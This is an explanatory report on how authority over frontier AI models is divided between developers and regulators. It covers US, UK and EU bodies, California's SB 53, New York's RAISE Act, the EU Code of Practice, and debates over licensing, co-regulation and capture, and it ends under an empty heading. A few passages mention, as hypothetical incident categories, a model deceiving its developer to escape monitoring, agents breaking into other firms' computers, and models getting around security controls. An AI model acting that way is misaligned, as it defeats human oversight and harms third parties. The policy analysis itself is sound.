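# Sharing authority between frontier AI developers and national or regional regulators

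## Who has power over a frontier model, and what consent means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, alter or copy the model, so holding the weights is the closest thing to possessing it.

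Public authorities, meaning any government bodies with a say over models, became involved later and in different roles. Some test models, some collect reports, and some can fine a developer or demand that it withdraw a model. Many of their dealings with developers are by agreement, and the arrangements called "voluntary" vary greatly in strength.

Laws need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines one as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

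### The main public bodies

The U.S. government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its agreements with developers were signed under the older name. It has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

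Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after launch, by agreement with the companies. In a review of its first year, it described the companies as "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models".

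The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it gained powers to investigate and enforce on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

California and New York have gone furthest among US states in legislating for frontier developers. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports and the Attorney General enforces the law. New York's RAISE Act gives rulemaking and enforcement authority to the Department of Financial Services from 1 January 2027, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

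### One model, from training to withdrawal

Suppose a large California company trains a model over the winter of 2026–27 and starts selling it in California, New York and Paris in the spring.

During training, the model exists only on machines that the company owns or rents, and only the company's staff can access it. The company needs no state or federal licence to start training. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for development or release. California requires the company to publish a safety framework explaining which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using the model inside the company. Every three months,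 or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that internal use. The state therefore learns about an unreleased model mainly from the developer's own summary.

The company runs the first tests and decides which outsiders may test its model. CAISI, which is part of the US standards institute NIST, gets access by agreement with the developer. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, NIST explained in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, because a model's refusals could otherwise hide what it can do. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. The EU's AI Office can act without the developer's agreement. It can evaluate a model if the developer's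 documents leave gaps or the Office's panel of scientific experts raises an alert, and it can demand access to the source code, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. European Commission guidance confirms that the EU's AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, including companies based in California.

The company also decides when to release the model, which customers get it first, and whether to run it on its own servers or publish the weights for others to download. California requires a transparency report by the day of release, summarizing the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. New York requires the same report, as Morrison Foerster noted in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Publishing the report satisfies the requirement, and neither state has to approve the contents first. In California,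 giving a model to an evaluator does not count as deployment, so a developer can let testers in early without triggering the release duties.

Once customers are using the model, the company has the records of use and usually notices trouble first, so public authorities depend on what it reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify if it materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another firm's computers and hurt nobody might fall outside the definition. California also protects employees who take evidence of serious danger to the Attorney General or a federal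 authority, which gives authorities a second source of information.

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers by switching it off, but it cannot retrieve weights that others have already downloaded. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. American law provides less authority of this kind. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, was still calling that month for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

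### Ownership, statute and informal influence

The company's power in this example comes from ownership and contract. It owns the weights, employs the people who understand them and sets the terms on which customers use them. Government testers also get access by contract, and the terms can change with politics. CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Private agreements have legal limits. In California, for example, a developer may not enforce a contract that stops covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

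A statute applies whether or not the developer agrees to it. The legislature sets a duty, names the body that enforces it and attaches a penalty. An executive order is weaker because it is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The June 2026 order changed what officials would offer developers and ask of them, but developers could still refuse.

Informal influence is anything that moves a decision without a contract or a legal duty, such as an official's displeasure, the prospect of new legislation, or bad publicity. It runs in several directions. President Trump declined to sign a draft of the June order that gave the government 90 days of early access to new models because he was concerned about stifling innovation. Less than two weeks later he signed a version with 30 days, the only substantive difference that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found between the two texts.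 Governments also pressure each other. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate digital law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". The AI Office gained its own power to fine American developers days later.

Influence also shifts authority within a government without a change in the law. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Political staff may then handle the results from a developer that signed an agreement with a technical agency.

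### Four kinds of consent

A consent norm is an expectation that one party will not act without another's agreement. In frontier AI, that agreement can be any of four acts, and people who confuse them tend to assume a signatory agreed to more than it did.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to have their models evaluated before release and assessed further afterwards, under agreements CAISI announced on 5 May 2026. According to NIST, the agreements also provide for the exchange of information. NIST's announcement contains no promise to hold a model back if the results are bad, and NIST calls any resulting product improvements voluntary.

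A government may agree to a release. The United States has no licence to grant, so the clearest current example is partial. A developer that joins the framework in the June order can give the government access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with federal officials. If the officials accept a list of partners, such as rural hospitals and community banks, they have agreed to a limited release. They have not approved anything if they only have access to the model until the 30 days run out.

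A regional government may agree to national law. The New York office that will administer the RAISE Act may approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state would then be choosing to accept a national rule. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law whether or not the state agrees, and Congress is still arguing over how far preemption should go. In the United Kingdom, a devolved legislature can agree to let the national parliament make law in the devolved legislature's field, which is called legislative consent.

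A country may agree to an international arrangement, usually through one of its agencies. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on best practices in evaluation and share research findings. The agreement gives neither country a vote on the other's laws and imposes no duties on developers.

None of these agreements implies the others. A company that has let CAISI test its model must still produce the transparency report California requires, and the AI Office can still open an investigation.

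### Binding, non-binding and the pressure in between

An agreement is binding if a court or agency will act against a party that breaks it. California can seek a civil penalty from a developer that departs from its own published framework. NIST has announced no penalty for a developer that stops sending models to CAISI. The safety accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

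Wording is a poor guide to whether compliance is optional. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but Christoph describes this as a power to require them, backed by fines.

Developers' voluntary promises can also become legally binding. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks by choice, but the California Legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently, so it required large developers to publish them. A large developer still writes most of its framework, but it must now comply with what it wrote and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. Similarly, if a developer under scrutiny offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make that offer binding by decision and close the matter.

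Refusing a voluntary request can still put a company at a disadvantage, because the body that makes the request often holds other powers. For example, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and Meta has not. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will receive more trust, while companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Meta is free to stay out, but it may face more scrutiny and spend more staff time responding to it.

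In Britain, possible legislation puts pressure on developers. *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a statutory version. A developer that refused testing by UK AISI would give him an argument for one. The American risk is harder to see from outside. Davis Wright Tremaine questioned whether officials might use the early-access period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. The thresholds that bring a model into the scheme are classified, so the government could widen or narrow its review without public notice.

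### Information on one side, the mandate on the other

Developers know how their models were built and how they behave, while public authorities have the legal mandate and answer to the people who would bear the harm. Governments also know some things that companies do not. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for what became UK AISI, argues that only governments can run evaluations touching national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A good test of whether a model could help build a weapon may need both the developer's access and the state's secrets.

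Each side can obstruct the other. A developer can delay or limit access, or redact what it publishes. California permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided the company describes and justifies them as far as those concerns allow and keeps the unredacted text for five years. Hiring outside evaluators does not by itself solve the problem. The Associated Press reported that companies can limit what evaluators see and can dispense with their evaluations.

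An authority can leave a willing developer unsure what is expected of it. In September 2026 the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An authority can also lack the staff to use its powers. When the AI Office's enforcement powers began, it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement work, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

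## Deciding who should make which decision

Oversight of a frontier model involves several separate decisions, and the body best placed to make one may be badly placed to make another. Anyone designing an arrangement therefore needs to list the decision rights, meaning the recognised powers to make particular decisions, and assign each one. Seven cover most of what developers and public authorities argue about:

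- Writing the standard: deciding what developers must do, such as which dangers they must test for and how they must protect a model's weights.
- Setting the threshold: deciding which models or companies the standard covers, and how capable a model must be before stricter duties apply.
- Testing: measuring what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.
- Approving release: deciding whether a model may go to customers or into use inside the company.
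- Receiving incident reports: learning what went wrong, with a right to ask follow-up questions.
- Ordering a halt: stopping the training, use or sale of a model.
- Revising the rules: changing the standard, the threshold or the procedures as models change.

Whoever sets the threshold has a lot of power, because a strict standard protects nobody if no model is capable enough to fall under it. Thresholds also go out of date. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that a system's capabilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A threshold based on training compute doesn't account for either. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large AI developers as companies instead.

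### Five criteria and two decisions

Five criteria help in choosing who should make a decision. The first is whether a party has the information the decision depends on, or can get it in time. The second is whether it has an incentive to decide well or badly. The third is whether it is accountable to voters, courts or a legislature that can correct it. The fourth is how quickly it can act compared with how quickly the harm could spread. The fifth is whether it answers to the people who would get hurt, many of whom are neither the developer's customers nor residents of its home state.

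The table below applies these criteria to two decisions. One is setting the level of hacking skill at which a model needs stricter security. The other is ordering a halt when a model's agents are already breaking into other companies' computers. The scores are rough judgements of how well each party would make each decision if it had the legal power to act.

| Decision | Who decides | Information | Incentives | Accountability | Speed | Harm to outsiders |
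|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Developer | High | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Setting the threshold | Independent verifier | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Setting the threshold | State | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Setting the threshold | National authority | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Setting the threshold | International body | Low | Medium | Low | Low | High |
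| Ordering a halt | Developer | High | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Ordering a halt | Independent verifier | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Ordering a halt | State | Low | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Ordering a halt | National authority | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Ordering a halt | International body | Low | Medium | Low | Low | High |

The criteria matter to different degrees in each decision, so adding up the scores would be a mistake. A threshold can take months to set, so the developer's speed matters little, but its interest in a lenient threshold matters a lot. A national authority is the better choice, provided that developers must hand over their test results. It scores only medium on incentives because governments also want their own companies to win. President Trump, for example, has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules.

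Accountability to voters and concern for harm to outsiders also favor different decision-makers. A state legislature answers to its voters, but most victims of a large cyberattack would probably live elsewhere. An international body could represent more of them, but voters have almost no way to remove its officials.

In an emergency, the developer has better information than the regulator and can act faster, switching the model off within minutes. Its incentives are also better here than when setting the threshold, since an attack in progress exposes it to lawsuits and bad publicity. It may still hesitate if stopping means losing customers. The practical answer is to split the decision by requiring the developer to stop the model at once and letting the national authority order a halt if it does not. The authority can also decide when the model may restart, because that decision is less urgent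 and the developer has an obvious interest in restarting early.

The same reasoning gives a starting assignment for all seven rights.

| Decision right | Main holder | Others with a part |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | National authority | Developers and verifiers help to draft it |
| Setting the threshold | National authority | Developers supply test results |
| Testing | Developer | A government agency or licensed verifier repeats the most important tests |
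| Approving release | Developer below the threshold, national authority above it | Verifiers report to the authority |
| Receiving incident reports | National authority | Affected states and foreign agencies get copies |
| Ordering a halt | National authority, with a duty on the developer to stop first | Courts review the order |
| Revising the rules | National authority, on a fixed timetable | The legislature sets limits, and outsiders can propose changes |

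This assignment depends on a national authority with a statute and enough staff. The United States had no such authority in late 2026, so California and New York were writing standards and receiving reports by default. People also seriously disagree about whether public authorities should hold so many of these rights.

### Developer-led governance

Under developer-led governance, companies write their own safety frameworks, set their own thresholds and decide when to release their models. Public authorities advise the companies and test models with their agreement.

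Supporters of self-regulation can point out that a developer's staff see a dangerous capability first and can respond in weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic needed no statute to make this plan. Competition may also spread good practice, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practice persuaded them, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in that practice.

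Developers could go further and act together. Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails.

The main objection to voluntary rules is that they cover only the companies that accept them, and a company that skips an expensive precaution gains on those that take it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that the industry should police itself at all and called the existing race for market share "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Amodei partly agrees. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that it takes only one company going back on its voluntary commitments to endanger the public.

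Amodei replies that legislation takes time and AI is advancing quickly, so companies should set standards together while lawmakers work. He made that case in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This is a good argument for developers acting before lawmakers do, but it gives no reason to leave the decisions with developers permanently, and Amodei does not claim that it does. He also wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

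### Co-regulation

In co-regulation, industry helps to write or apply rules that a public authority approves and can enforce. The EU's Code of Practice is one example. Supporters of co-regulation argue that it combines the developers' knowledge with the state's power to punish. Much of the theory comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite.

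Ayres and Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. If the company does not respond, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Persuasion works because both sides know the regulator can escalate. The regulator needs a range of sanctions because persuasion alone cannot compel a stubborn company, and a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will seldom dare to use it.

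The book also describes "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and the company can then be punished for breaking them. California's SB 53 is similar, but doesn't require anyone to approve a developer's framework before it takes effect. The EU's AI Office has powers at several levels of the pyramid, from requests for information to fines and withdrawal, while CAISI has little beyond the base.

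The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a different form of co-regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Every developer must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice, which gives the regulators a reason to find cheaper and better methods. The government supervises the regulators and can revoke their licences. Hadfield and Clark wanted to draw private money and expertise into regulation because governments struggle to keep up with the technology.

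The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, borrows part of this idea. It would license outside organisations, called independent verifiers, to assess whether each very large developer has a framework that would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the developer followed it. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising so far because it can adapt, since it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute. An earlier draft put CAISI in charge of licensing the verifiers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The market for verifiers would be narrower than Hadfield and Clark's, because verifiers would judge a developer's rules rather than supply their own.

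Verifiers that compete for developers' business may compete by being lenient, which is the main objection to this design. Its supporters reply that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it first has to know which verifiers are lenient. Accident rates would help reveal this for cars or medical devices, but there is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. The government would have to repeat some of the tests itself, using the kind of technical staff the design was supposed to make less necessary.

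Companies may also satisfy only the letter of the rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that developers will prepare one document for the law and another "for real" if they need to. Regulators have some protection against this if they can reject a weak framework, which California's cannot do.

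### Statutory licensing

A licensing law would require a developer to get a public authority's permission before training or releasing a model above the threshold. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of them employees of AI companies, set out the case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The paper identifies three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people misusing a model after release, and a model can spread quickly once others can copy it. If the harm may be severe and irreversible, the public needs protection before release, because fining the company afterwards is too late.

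"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed that safety standards be set through public processes involving experts and affected groups. The standards would include risk assessments before deployment, outside scrutiny of models, and monitoring after deployment. The paper also proposed registration and reporting requirements so that governments can see what developers are doing. To make developers comply, it suggested giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers or requiring licences for deployment or, more intrusively, for development. It acknowledged the risks of slowing innovation and of industry capturing the regulator.

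The usual objection is delay. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called one proposal for testing and approving models a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes him warning that models would wait in line while China pulled ahead.

Supporters of licensing can answer by requiring licences only for the few most capable models and giving the authority a deadline. They can also replace the licence with a power to block, so that a developer may proceed if the authority does nothing, instead of having to wait. An understaffed agency then delays fewer models but may also miss a dangerous one.

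Government can still intervene if legislators reject a licensing law. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that officials might rely on old and possibly questionable powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. A statute with a defined procedure would also protect developers from that.

### What developers now ask for

Developers' positions have moved towards binding law. Anthropic had mostly supported transparency requirements, but in June 2026 it called for mandatory third-party testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, and cited the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft as a template, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

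Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek global coordination. He described regulation of all US frontier companies as the most effective way to slow development, since it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate.

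His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November 2026 with five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives them in detail:

- Developers would assess risks before releasing a frontier model, and also when they begin training one or using it internally. They would disclose serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models. The authorities could block release, training or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable, following a defined procedure.
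- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

Amodei would give public authorities the power to order a halt and some of the power to revise the rules. Companies that comply would still be liable under existing law. He wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. The proposed wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying voluntarily.

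OpenAI has also changed its position. In August 2025 it warned California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in a letter about a patchwork of state rules. A year later it asked California to add rules to SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the company's requests include common testing protocols, incident-reporting rules, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and mandatory evaluations of a model's alignment before deployment.

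Hours after Amodei published Part 2, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that, under this proposal, developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. The same column quoted Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, as seeing "no path forward without regulation".

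Some lawmakers want to go further than any of these companies. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, may soon face this choice in practice, as Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

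### Testing the capture objection

When companies ask for regulation, critics suspect regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public come to serve the companies they cover. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Sacks makes that charge against Amodei's plan, arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the many businesses building small custom models cannot.

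Anthropic's motives are hard to establish, but the terms of its proposal can be examined. Under some of them, the company would remain liable for harm it caused through carelessness even if it complied, and would face stricter state laws. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. The waiting period is more ambiguous because it could delay every frontier developer for a similar time, which might suit a company already ahead, as Karpf judged Anthropic to be in September.

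The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's June blueprint for federal regulation covered preemption of state law in far more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors the system would depend on. A developer would benefit from preemption immediately, while policymakers would still have to build most of the safeguards.

Licensing is the design most open to Sacks's objection, and much depends on where the threshold is set. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, complains that sample legislation from Anthropic defines frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Anthropic's June framework uses the same number but covers only developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A bill that keeps both the compute and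 financial conditions would leave out small companies however much compute they use. That lowers the barrier to entry, but a smaller company can also release a dangerous model, and anyone who downloads its weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

Co-regulation gives companies more ways to influence the outcome, because they help to write the rules and may pay the people who check their compliance. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points to financial and personal ties between Anthropic and evaluators the company favours. A bill by Representative Sam Liccardo carries the same risk. Under it, CAISI would identify the industry's best practices for a type of safety risk and shield models that meet them from state liability for that risk. Liccardo expects CAISI to raise the standard as practices improve, but if the leading developers all neglect the same danger, the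 best practice among them may still be poor.

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to bring in public interest groups as a third party, with the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue. A company would then have to win over these groups as well as the officials. Employees can serve as a similar check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

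The risk that companies will capture a regulator is a poor argument for developer-led governance, which already lets companies make the decisions that critics fear they would control through the regulator. Developer-led governance does spare new companies the cost of compliance, which is a real advantage. But if the leading developers agreed to slow down, they could protect their position just as a licensing law might, and smaller competitors would have no official procedure for objecting.

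## Writing the shared safety standard

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is an example of co-regulation. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as assessing serious risks and keeping models secure. The code describes in much more detail how a company can meet those duties. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the duties either way.

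### Which models the strictest duties cover

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. Under *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is lower than California's, so the EU's strictest duties apply to smaller models.

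A provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Suppose one company trains a mediocre model with 2 × 10^25 operations, while a rival trains a much better one with 8 × 10^24. The first company could contest the presumption, and the Commission could designate the rival's model.

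The Commission can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within a few months. The result is public, whereas the American threshold for early government access is classified.

### Independent experts drafted the code

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair working groups and draft the code, rather than writing it itself or leaving it to the companies. Nine of them signed the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper that set out the case for licensing. In a statement on a website run by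 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, the nine wrote that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier.

Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the code, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders, commented on successive drafts. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which later drew complaints.

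The code changed considerably during drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. It dropped key performance indicators, which would have given outsiders fixed measures of whether a company was keeping its commitments. The drafters strengthened the reporting commitments instead and told readers not to expect the indicators to return. They also added a standard form for documenting models.

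The final version of the code appeared on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter had 10 commitments, down from 16 in the March draft. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

The developers and the Commission each had some leverage. Any developer could refuse to sign, so a code that the leading companies rejected would have achieved little. But the Act allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025, so a company that wanted a say in the details had a reason to help finish the code.

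### What a signatory promises on safety

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. Its main duties are:

- Write a safety framework explaining how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, and give it to the AI Office.
- Assess every covered model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other systemic risks.
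- Define in advance how much risk is acceptable, and hold the model back or restrict it if the risk is higher.
- Have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.
- Protect unreleased weights against theft, including by insiders.
- Send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time of release.
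- Report serious incidents quickly. The first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The company still decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the company's framework and can question it, but the company does not need the Office's approval before release. This arrangement is stricter than California's SB 53, which does not require companies to report on each model to a supervisor that can order changes. It is less strict than Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, which requires the regulator's approval.

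CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. It also thought the chapter might shape expectations in other countries. Developers usually sell the same model in Europe and America, so running one set of tests for both may be cheaper than two.

### Did industry weaken the code?

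Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that developers had privileged access to the drafters and used it to weaken the text. They pointed to the separate workshops, which gave model providers more direct contact with the chairs than most civil society groups had. In March, several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act had already objected that the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks every covered developer must assess to a list of risks for developers to consider.

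The Commission replied that developers needed their own workshops because they would have to apply the code. The drafters had also strengthened reporting duties to compensate for the missing performance indicators. Industry did not get everything it wanted. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

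The critics are right that some of the changes suited industry, and unequal access is a fair complaint whether or not it affected the code. It is harder to show that lobbying caused the changes. The drafters may have had their own reasons, since a shorter code with fewer fixed indicators is also easier to keep up to date. But without those indicators, outsiders depend more on the AI Office's judgement of whether a company has kept its commitments.

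Drafters who copy this procedure could reduce the suspicion with little effort. They could publish each developer's written comments next to the changes that followed, with a reason for accepting or rejecting each comment. They could also offer civil society groups as many meetings with the chairs as developers get.

### Signing, signing in part and declining

The European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. Besides the large American developers, they include Europe's Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere, and several small firms far from the frontier. No Chinese developer is on the list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

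A signatory can demonstrate compliance by following the code, and the Commission expects this to reduce paperwork and increase legal certainty. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But it can still ask a signatory questions, test its model and penalise it for breaking the Act.

A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did, must comply through what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". In practice, it must explain how its own methods satisfy each duty and give the European Commission evidence to assess. For example, it could submit its existing safety framework with a comparison against the code and defend the places where the framework does less. It can also sign later, because the Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline.

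The code requires outside testing of models with systemic risk. Article 55 of the AI Act, which contains the duties for these models, requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify that outsiders must do it, though Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the use of external experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the Act. A company that has not signed the code could argue that its own testers are enough, and the Commission would have to decide whether they were.

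Signatories also have a forum, the Signatory Taskforce, for settling what the code means. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which works on applying the code consistently. This can clear up an ambiguity faster than redrafting the code, but companies that didn't sign have no seat on the taskforce.

### The powers behind the code

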